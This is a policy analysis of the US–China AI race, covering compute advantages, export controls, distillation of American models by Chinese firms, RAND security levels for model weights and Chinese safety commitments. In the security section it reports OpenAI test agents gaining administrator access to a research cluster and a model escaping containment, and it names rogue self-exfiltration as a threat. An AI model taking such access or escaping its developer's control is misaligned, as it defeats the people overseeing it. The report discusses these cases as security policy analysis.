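Nobody has measured *d*, but one published estimate implies a value. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the American lead at about 4–8 months in August 2026. It also estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies distil American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered (AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). If the lead is six months, taking a year to close it implies that half of Chinese progress depends on American work. The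 share would be two-thirds for a four-month lead and one-third for an eight-month lead.

The formula probably underestimates how long the last stretch would take. A follower has less to copy as it gets closer, and nothing to copy once it draws level, so overtaking takes more original research than catching up does. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* said distillation "keeps you behind". But the formula leaves out the possibility that the Chinese government would see an American slowdown as an opportunity and spend more.

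Anthropic's recent delay was much smaller than any of the slowdowns in the table. Six weeks without progress would shorten the US lead by at most six weeks, and only if every other American company also stopped. If OpenAI or Google kept going, Chinese developers would still have to catch up with that company's models.

### The American advantage in compute

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He argues that this advantage, more than the US lead of a few months, is what would let the United States pace AI development without being overtaken. Pacing here means limits on research, such as a cap on the compute used for it, while companies continue to deploy AI. He assumes that pacing would help safety and does not argue for it.

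Other estimates of the compute advantage are similar or somewhat lower. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or roughly seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave shares of 77% and 12%, or a little over six to one.

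Some of the difference comes from which chips count as Chinese. A count by country leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. The research firm Rhodium Group instead counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, and expects a ratio of about six to one in 2027 unless the United States tightens its controls (*Recursive Self-Denial*).

More compute does not make research proportionally faster, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. That is close to a square-root relationship, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87.

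Under a square-root relationship, cutting a company's research compute slows its progress by a smaller proportion. If a company moves half of its research compute to safety work, it still improves its models at about 70% of its former speed. If it moves three-quarters, it still runs at half speed. In the example above, Western developers at half speed would therefore have three-quarters of their research compute free for safety, security or paying customers.

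Parrack describes two ways a leading American company could use a 3.5-fold compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart. It could match the Chinese company's research with about 29% of its own compute, leaving 71% for other work. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company does. That would take 57% of its compute and make its research about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese company's, so its lead would grow while the other 43% went to safety and security.

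Deeper cuts to the compute used for improving models would let Chinese developers narrow the gap. The AI Futures Project proposes that once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies should have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Only 5% would remain for improving their models. If a company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival, that 5% equals 17.5% of the rival's total, so the rival could progress faster by putting more than that into research. The AI Futures Project accepts that a slowdown by the United States alone can gain only about a year.

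### Why hasn't the gap grown already?

Parrack's estimate of research speed is hard to reconcile with the measured gap. If leading American companies did research 1.9 times as fast, Chinese companies would take a year to make the progress American companies make in about six months, and the gap would grow by nearly six months annually. But Dborin's average was flat, and the gap AISI measures in hacking has narrowed since 2025.

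One explanation is that Chinese companies copy the rest. They would need to get almost half of their progress from elsewhere, close to the share that the AI Futures Project's estimate implies. Both numbers are rough, and their agreement may be a coincidence.

Another explanation is that Chinese researchers make better use of what they have. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with competing against Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources", by doing well at known things such as data, algorithms and architecture. The difference in resources is large. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

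It may also be too early to see the full effect of compute on research. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. RAND noted in 2025 that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips could still train some. The advantage in compute is therefore likely to matter more over the next few years than it has over the past two.

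Parrack's second argument does not depend on research speed. Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. Suppose China has one unit of compute and puts half of it into research. If the United States has nine units and puts the same amount into research, it has 8.5 units left for other uses, compared with China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If three American companies each put half a unit into research, 7.5 units are left and the ratio is 15 to one.

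### What could undo the advantage?

Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might collapse, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling matters because the nine-to-one ratio compares countries, while individual companies train the models. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest Chinese developer holds a third of China's compute. An American company with 3.5 times as much compute as that developer would have only about 1.2 times the Chinese total. If Beijing combined all its companies' chips in one project, that project would almost match the biggest American developer, though it would leave no compute for Chinese customers. The United States would still have far more compute overall, but American companies could use that advantage at the frontier only if they could pool their chips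 too.

Export controls are a more immediate weakness. Anthropic says Chinese companies get around them by smuggling American chips and by renting them in foreign data centres. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Renting was legal because the law covered chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

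In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close the rental loophole. Rhodium Group reports that the rule also requires licences for exports to five countries from which chips are likely to reach China. The firm worked out what might happen if the government enforces strict controls, or if it makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers.

The last column of this table extends Parrack's estimate to Rhodium Group's scenarios, assuming that the leading American company's compute advantage changes in proportion to the national one.

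| Scenario | American compute compared with Chinese | Leading American company's research speed compared with its Chinese counterpart's |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate, 2026 | 9 times | 1.9 times |
| Strict controls, 2027 | 12 times | 2.2 times |
| Strict controls, 2030, weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | 17 times | 2.6 times |
| Strict controls, 2030, strong growth in Chinese chipmaking | 5 times | 1.4 times |
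| Looser controls, 2030, weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | 5 times | 1.4 times |
| Looser controls, 2030, strong growth in Chinese chipmaking | 3 times | 1.1 times |

In the bottom row, American companies would have almost no extra speed to give up for caution. The two rows with a five-to-one ratio show that Chinese chip factories could matter as much as American rules by 2030. Opponents of strict controls argue that the controls push China to build those factories sooner.

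Chinese chip factories are far behind for now. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer, and slower ones, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, has built the machines needed for the most advanced chips. AI Futures Project expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Rhodium Group thinks American policy will most likely fall somewhere between its two scenarios.

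An accidental loss of the lead is harder to rule out. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But the United States would have to notice in time, which is difficult when China has unreleased models, and American companies would then need time to train something better. If the true gap is six months and Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, American companies could work at half speed for a year before China caught up. A government could then wait some months and still react. If the gap is three months, it would have to start reacting almost at once. Slowing down is therefore safer if companies decide in advance when they will speed up again, and choose a point well before parity.

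### Is it a new missile gap?

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect slowing down to let China win misjudge China's capabilities. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles and that the United States was ahead.

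The comparison fits compute well. By every estimate above, the United States has at least six times as much compute as China, and Anthropic reports that executives at top Chinese AI companies worry about falling further behind because they don't have enough chips.

The comparison with Soviet missiles fits the models less well. American analysts had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 and test it. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working out attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Most people who worry about China today know that the United States is ahead but fear that it will lose its lead.

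Anthropic makes that case in its paper on 2028. The paper put the American lead at "at least several months" in May 2026, even though Chinese companies were short of chips. It argues that the United States could have a lead of 12–24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped distillation, but that Chinese models would be only a few months behind if it did nothing. On this view, the American advantage in compute does little good while Chinese companies can rent American chips and copy American models.

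Vagle and Anthropic's Amodei both want to slow the frontier. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies believe the United States can safely pace itself only if it slows China down at the same time. For Anthropic, pacing therefore requires strict export controls. Parrack also treats the failure of those controls as a threat to his argument, so he and Anthropic differ mainly in how secure they think the American advantage already is.

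They also draw different conclusions from copying. Anthropic treats it as a reason the American lead is fragile. But if Chinese companies get half their progress from American work, they will stay fairly close behind however fast American companies go, and will slow down when American companies do. The United States would then gain less by racing and lose less by slowing down.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens when AI can build its own successors without human help. Rhodium Group says the fundamental question is whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the effects are gradual, the United States could lose a few months and recover them with its extra compute. If they are sudden, the country that gets there first might keep its lead for good, and three months is a thin margin. Compute would also matter more in that case. A sudden takeoff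 therefore strengthens Parrack's argument if the two sides reach it together, but weakens it if American companies have slowed so much that Chinese companies get there first.

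## Can better security protect a Western lead?

Better security can protect a Western lead against theft, but it does less against copying by paying customers and nothing against rivals who make the same discoveries themselves. It is also the kind of restraint least likely to help China. A company that guards its work spends money and accepts some inconvenience, but its competitors then have to do more of that work themselves, even if no Chinese developer promises anything.

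### How a lead leaks

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model. A Chinese developer with enough chips could soon run a stolen American model, strip out its safeguards and build on it. But the weights are a large file, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network, which gives it more time to notice. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes about nine days.

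Research secrets are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. An employee can give one away in a short conversation or a few lines of code, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect them. But a rival who learns a technique still needs chips and time to train a model with it.

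American companies have invested heavily in guarding their models' weights, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that distillation gets around those defences because it trains a new model using only the existing model's answers. Once one Chinese company has trained a model this way, others can distil that model in turn.

### RAND's five security levels

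The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level on the scale describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

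| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
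| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A Chinese intelligence operation against the best American model would be at level 4 or 5. Companies don't say publicly which level they meet, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

Western developers' promises give some indication of how well they protect their models. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard meant to stop criminals and most insiders, but it explicitly excluded sophisticated state attackers, so its target was roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, which used RAND's scale directly, recommended level 2 for models with certain dangerous hacking or biological abilities and level 4 only for models that could fully automate AI research.

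Probably no company meets level 5, because specialists are still writing its requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a Substack article, describes a task force that is still building prototypes.

Parrack wrote in October 2026 that frontier companies were not on track to keep out state attackers and would probably need help. He cites the 2024 RAND report, but newer evidence also supports him. In July, OpenAI's own test agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and in September another model escaped after the company had tightened its security. These agents started inside OpenAI's systems, so they tested its defences against insiders more than its defences against outsiders. Still, a company that struggles to contain its own agents would probably also struggle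 to stop a foreign intelligence service that had gained access to its network.

### Who has distilled American models?

Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object to competitors distilling American models through fake accounts and against the terms of use.

CNAS describes four ways to use a stronger model in training a weaker one:

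- **Synthetic data.** The stronger model writes examples for the weaker one to learn from.
- **Reasoning.** The stronger model spells out how it reached an answer, and the weaker one learns to imitate the steps.
- **Cleaning.** The stronger model removes errors and duplicates from training data.
- **Grading.** The weaker model attempts hard problems, and the stronger one judges the results.

Grading helps most with work that a simple program can't check. For example, judging whether somebody has correctly translated a large program into another language takes a very capable model.

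The most detailed accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges came to 150–400 billion tokens. The table divides his total among the three companies in proportion to their exchanges.

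| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | Coding, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 120–325 billion | Coding, using tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical records of the requests and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic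 to that model within 24 hours.

The US government then made similar accusations. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts both statements.

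In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

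DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They accepted that V3, the model R1 was built on, had probably been trained on AI-written text from the public web. The agencies now contradict that account, saying that DeepSeek ran organised distillation campaigns to train both models.

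DeepSeek's answer does show a weakness in Bessent's evidence. Traces of an American model in a Chinese one could come from public web pages. Anthropic's account records are better evidence of deliberate copying, although outsiders can't inspect them.

Some of the evidence of distillation comes from China. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found Chinese papers that openly describe imitating the reasoning of Western models from 2023 and 2024. The account records and the Chinese papers leave little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, but it is much less certain how much they gain.

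### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The three American agencies say distillation is "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI. Fedasiuk, writing a month earlier, thought it explained less than many in Washington would like to believe. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot itself developed its method for running swarms of agents. He expects that ending illicit distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

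The amounts of text detected support different conclusions about each company. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. A third of what Anthropic detected would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims. The three companies also took unequal shares, with DeepSeek's detected traffic smaller than R1's set of examples and MiniMax's perhaps 20 to 50 times larger. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, calls the likely effect of the three campaigns "very mixed" and notes that nobody knows how much the companies used Claude or other American models undetected.

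Properly measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't answer the question either, because they have more than one plausible explanation. Chinese models do relatively well at science and programming and worse at abstract puzzles, which might be because science and programming skills are easier to copy through distillation, or because developers concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

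CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not bother with distillation unless it benefited them. That is a good reason to think distillation is worth its cost. But the cost is low compared with training a frontier model, so the benefit could be small.

### How companies work together against distillation

Each American company sees only the requests sent to its own systems, so a distiller can spread its work across several providers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Anthropic also passes technical indicators to cloud companies and the authorities.

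This cooperation has gaps. CNAS reports that legal constraints and privacy rules limit what companies can tell each other during a campaign. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through its cloud service and promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers. Anthropic may therefore be unable to see a distiller who uses Claude through Amazon. Cloud companies also have less reason to look for distillers, since they profit from offering many models, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

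Governments could close some of these gaps. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that such distillation is illegal and to make it easier for American companies to share information about it. In April 2026 a House committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish companies that do it. Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would instead sanction companies that use fraud on a large scale.

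Some Americans don't want to stop distillation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said "I would do nothing" and suggested an American distillation regime, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). Such a regime would help American open-weight developers compete with Chinese ones, but it would also help China, because Chinese developers could download the resulting models.

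### What would the gap be if American companies slowed down?

How far Chinese developers trail today matters less than how far they would trail during a slowdown, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. Their post on the forum LessWrong considers a slowdown by American companies without any deal with China. To work out what would happen, they divide the sources of Chinese capability into two groups:

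- **Homegrown:** Chinese compute, talent and data.
- **American-derived:** smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments (sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning), espionage, researchers who return to China, and American models used as research assistants.

They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly matters a great deal and is relatively easy to fix. Even if returning researchers contributed more, a company couldn't remove what those researchers know.

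If Western developers slowed down, Chinese companies would gain less from distilling Western models, but smuggled chips would be just as useful for training their own. Stopping chip smuggling is mostly a job for governments. Rhodium Group reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

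In the earlier formula, Chinese developers took 24 months to close a six-month gap when Western developers worked at half speed and half of Chinese progress depended on Western work. If security measures block half of what Chinese developers take, their speed falls from 75% to 62.5% of full speed. The gap then closes by only an eighth of a month each month, so catching up takes 48 months.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on Western work | No leaks closed | Half closed | All closed |
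|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 16 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| Half | 24 months | 48 months | Never |

In the bottom-right case, both sides move at half speed and the gap stays at six months. These figures are optimistic about security because they assume that everything Chinese developers take from the West gets less useful as the West slows, which isn't true of chips. They also assume that Chinese developers don't make up for what they lose by doing more work of their own. And no company can close every leak while Western researchers publish papers.

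The table also shows why the disagreement about distillation matters. Closing half the leaks adds about three months to the Western lead if Western work contributes a quarter of Chinese progress, but two years if it contributes half.

Some knowledge also moves from Chinese companies to American ones. *America First*, another article on Substack, says that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques now central to American models. If Chinese companies become more secretive in response to American security, American companies will learn less from them.

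### What security costs and what it can't do

The highest levels of security would change how researchers work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights and set out five levels of protection, similar to those for model weights. They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, so that each employee learns only what their work requires. This is ordinary good practice at the lower levels, but the top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

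These restrictions slow research, because people solve problems faster when they can discuss them with colleagues on other projects. They could also make hiring harder. Many leading researchers at American AI companies grew up in China, and if vetting drove them away, those companies would lose talent and Chinese competitors might gain some of it. The two lower levels avoid most of these problems, so the first improvements have much smaller drawbacks relative to their benefits than the last ones.

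Defences against distillation have drawbacks too, including for honest customers. Many American developers now hide their models' written reasoning, which also makes it harder for customers to check an answer. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers often posed as such customers.

Insiders are a problem at every level, because employees need access to do their work. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. They said he copied material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Compartmentalisation limits how much any one person can take, though it would not have stopped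 Ding from taking what he needed for his job.

Security also can't prevent independent discovery. DeepSeek matched o1 within months even though OpenAI had kept the method secret. When a company releases a product, its competitors learn that the result is possible and worth looking for, even if the method stays secret.

Security can protect a lead without making the leading model safe. Protecting the weights of a misaligned model from theft does not stop its developer from running it and giving it access to other people's systems. But some security measures also help with misalignment. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists a rogue AI copying itself out of its developer's servers as one of the dangers that security should prevent. A limit on outgoing data can help prevent both this and theft by a spy.

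Better security can reduce misuse too. Anthropic warns that a model built through illicit distillation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If that model's developer publishes the weights, criminals get some of the abilities that the American company had restricted.

### Should security come before pacing?

Parrack argues that pacing gives companies time to improve security. In his view, a lead that China could take overnight by stealing weights or secrets is worth little, so American companies lose little by slowing down to protect it. Anthropic used its six-week delay partly to improve security.

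The opposite worry is that slowing down before the weights are secure makes a theft more valuable. A thief that copies the best American model and makes no progress of its own will be six months behind after six months if American companies work at full speed. If they work at half speed, it will be behind by only three months of full-speed work. If they halt, the stolen copy will still match the best American model.

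Protecting the weights is therefore nearly essential for a long slowdown. Defences against distillation are less urgent, because a company that copies a model's answers slows down when that model's developer does. A developer can also stop customers from distilling a new model by not selling access to it. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models therefore has some of the benefits of a security measure, but it costs much more in lost sales.

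But companies can't wait for complete security before they slow down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some measures at the highest security levels may need government support and years of preparation. The internet-wide swarm that Amodei fears could arrive well before those measures are ready. Nevo's IFP proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach that level sooner.

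Security work and a slowdown can overlap. A company can limit outgoing data, reduce the number of people with access to the weights and share warnings about distillation without waiting for a new kind of data centre. If it takes these steps first, a modest slowdown carries less risk, and the company can use the extra time to build defences against a state. A long halt would depend much more on those defences already working.

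## What have Chinese developers promised?

Most of the leading Chinese developers have promised to test their models, appoint safety teams and tell the public about risks. Only three have signed a promise to withhold a model they can't make safe, and when outsiders last checked, none of the three had published the risk thresholds that would define when the promise applies. Chinese promises therefore resemble Western ones more on safety measures than on withholding unsafe models, which is where the objection to Western restraint is strongest.

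### Zhipu's missing framework

At Seoul in May 2024, the Beijing company Zhipu promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not contain. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. No other Chinese company made that promise at the time, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered the Seoul commitments of limited use without companies from one of the two most important countries for frontier AI.

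By signing, Zhipu agreed to publish a safety framework, including its risk thresholds, before the Paris summit of February 2025. It had still not done so sixteen months after the deadline, according to *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu gave the same answer in the institute's survey. The institute's earlier table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), had listed the framework as published, but METR found none a month later, and Zhipu's own answer confirms that the listing was wrong.

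Zhipu claims to have more safety measures than it has published. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had not released it because the field was developing rapidly and many solutions were still uncertain. It also reported all five emergency measures on the institute's list, including a live drill within the past year and a tested ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

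If those answers are accurate, Zhipu already has much of the material for a framework. Rapid change is a weak reason to publish nothing, since signatories can revise their frameworks and Anthropic has gone through nine versions. Cohere, Naver and G42 all published frameworks even though they are behind the leaders, which would weaken any argument by Zhipu that its models trail by too much for the Seoul commitments to cover them.

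*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in August 2026 Zhipu did hold back a model's weights for two weeks. Zhipu announced the model, GLM-5.3, with its scores on two hacking tests, then evaluated its safety with vetted security partners before releasing the weights. After that, Zhipu could no longer control who used the model. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their models that are best at hacking, and can keep that restriction for as long as they like.

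The delay is slight evidence against the premise that Chinese developers will never match Western restraint. Zhipu tested the model before releasing it, roughly as the Seoul text describes. But Zhipu has not published thresholds, so nobody outside the company can tell which test result would have led it to withhold the weights permanently. The lack of thresholds matters more than it did in 2024, because by October 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking on Epoch AI's index.

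### Late signatures and absences

MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the Paris summit opened, so they could hardly have met the deadline, but they had still published nothing by December 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) also concluded that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

Singer reports that the people who drew up the commitments approached other Chinese companies about signing before the Seoul summit. He doesn't name the companies or give their reasons for staying out, and he warns against assuming that they lacked interest.

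One possible reason is that companies preferred to wait for a Chinese text. In his account of Chinese politics, ideas last longer in policy if officials can trace them to Chinese roots, so China often launches a domestic version of an international project before joining the original. In 2023 it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risks. But Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments without waiting, so other companies could have too. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed them in mid-2026, long after a Chinese text existed.

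### The Chinese industry commitments

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance launched the Chinese commitments on 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of the industry ministry. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called the commitments the Chinese industry's strongest collective position on AI safety so far.

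The 17 companies that signed were of several kinds:

- **Developers of large language models:** DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.
- **Internet and technology groups:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine.
- **Older AI and security companies:** 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime.
- **State telecoms companies:** China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

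All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments also signed China's domestic commitments. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the end of 2026, did not sign at Seoul. It was also not among the 17 companies that first signed the domestic commitments or the five that had joined them by July 2025.

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) contains the full text in English. The companies made six promises:

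1. **Safety teams.** Appoint a leader responsible for safety and a specialised team, set "realistic" risk baselines, and manage risks throughout development and deployment. Take appropriate precautions when releasing open-source models.
2. **Testing.** Red-team models before releasing or updating them, which means having experts try to make them fail or misbehave. For large models, concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on uses in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
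3. **Data security.** Detect training data that somebody has tampered with, encrypt business data, and stop models from revealing users' private information.
4. **Infrastructure security.** Monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems, carry out regular simulated break-ins, and prepare for incidents.
5. **Transparency.** Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what each model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
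6. **Research.** Study risks at the frontier, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

The commitments are voluntary, like those made at Seoul, and they carry no penalties.

### How the two texts differ

Singer found the two texts similar, and in places identical, and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. Despite their differences, both include red-teaming, transparency about what models can and can't do, and company staff responsible for safety.

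| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | AI models in general |
| Safety teams | Internal accountability, with enough resources | A named leader and a specialised team |
| Testing | Severe risks, before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-teaming before each release or update |
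| Security | Unreleased model weights, including against insiders | Training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate" precautions |
| Transparency | A published safety framework, with a deadline | Information about safety measures and models, with no set document or deadline |
| Risk thresholds | Points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | "Realistic" baselines chosen by the company |
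| If safeguards fail | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |

The last two rows matter most. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon and every safeguard the developer tries has failed. A Seoul signatory with a threshold for this risk has promised to shelve the model. A company that signed only the Chinese text has promised to test the model, manage the risk and tell the public about it, but it could release the model without breaking those promises.

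A baseline could work like a threshold if a company chose a strict one and stopped whenever a model missed it. But the original Chinese wording calls for baselines that fit practical needs, which leaves a company to weigh safety against its business, and it requires no action when a model misses them. Singer suggests that China left out red lines because its government relied on AI for economic growth. Officials were also still trying to reassure companies after an earlier crackdown on the tech industry.

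The Chinese text is broader in some respects. It also covers ordinary models, so a developer some months behind the leaders can't argue that its promises don't yet apply. Its commitment on open-source releases also fits Chinese developers better, since many of them publish their weights, though the word "appropriate" is very vague.

The two sets of signatories made different security promises. The Chinese promises cover customers' data and the computers that run AI systems, but don't mention model weights. This omission matters little while a developer gives its weights away, but it would matter more if Chinese companies kept their best models private. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that some were starting to do so.

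Chinese developers have committed to safety measures, at least on paper, but they have made almost no commitments to hold back.

### What the companies disclosed

CAICT soon asked the signatories to describe what they were doing, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing, with answers due by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI reports that CAICT pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when it encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, so the people running the Chinese commitments were evidently reading the Western ones closely.

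The results came out on 18 July 2025. By then 22 companies had signed. The new signatories were Honor, Vivo, ZTE and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Eighteen of the 22 disclosed something, according to *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. The alliance sorted their answers into 43 typical practices under the six promises and 20 labels such as red-team testing and emergency response.

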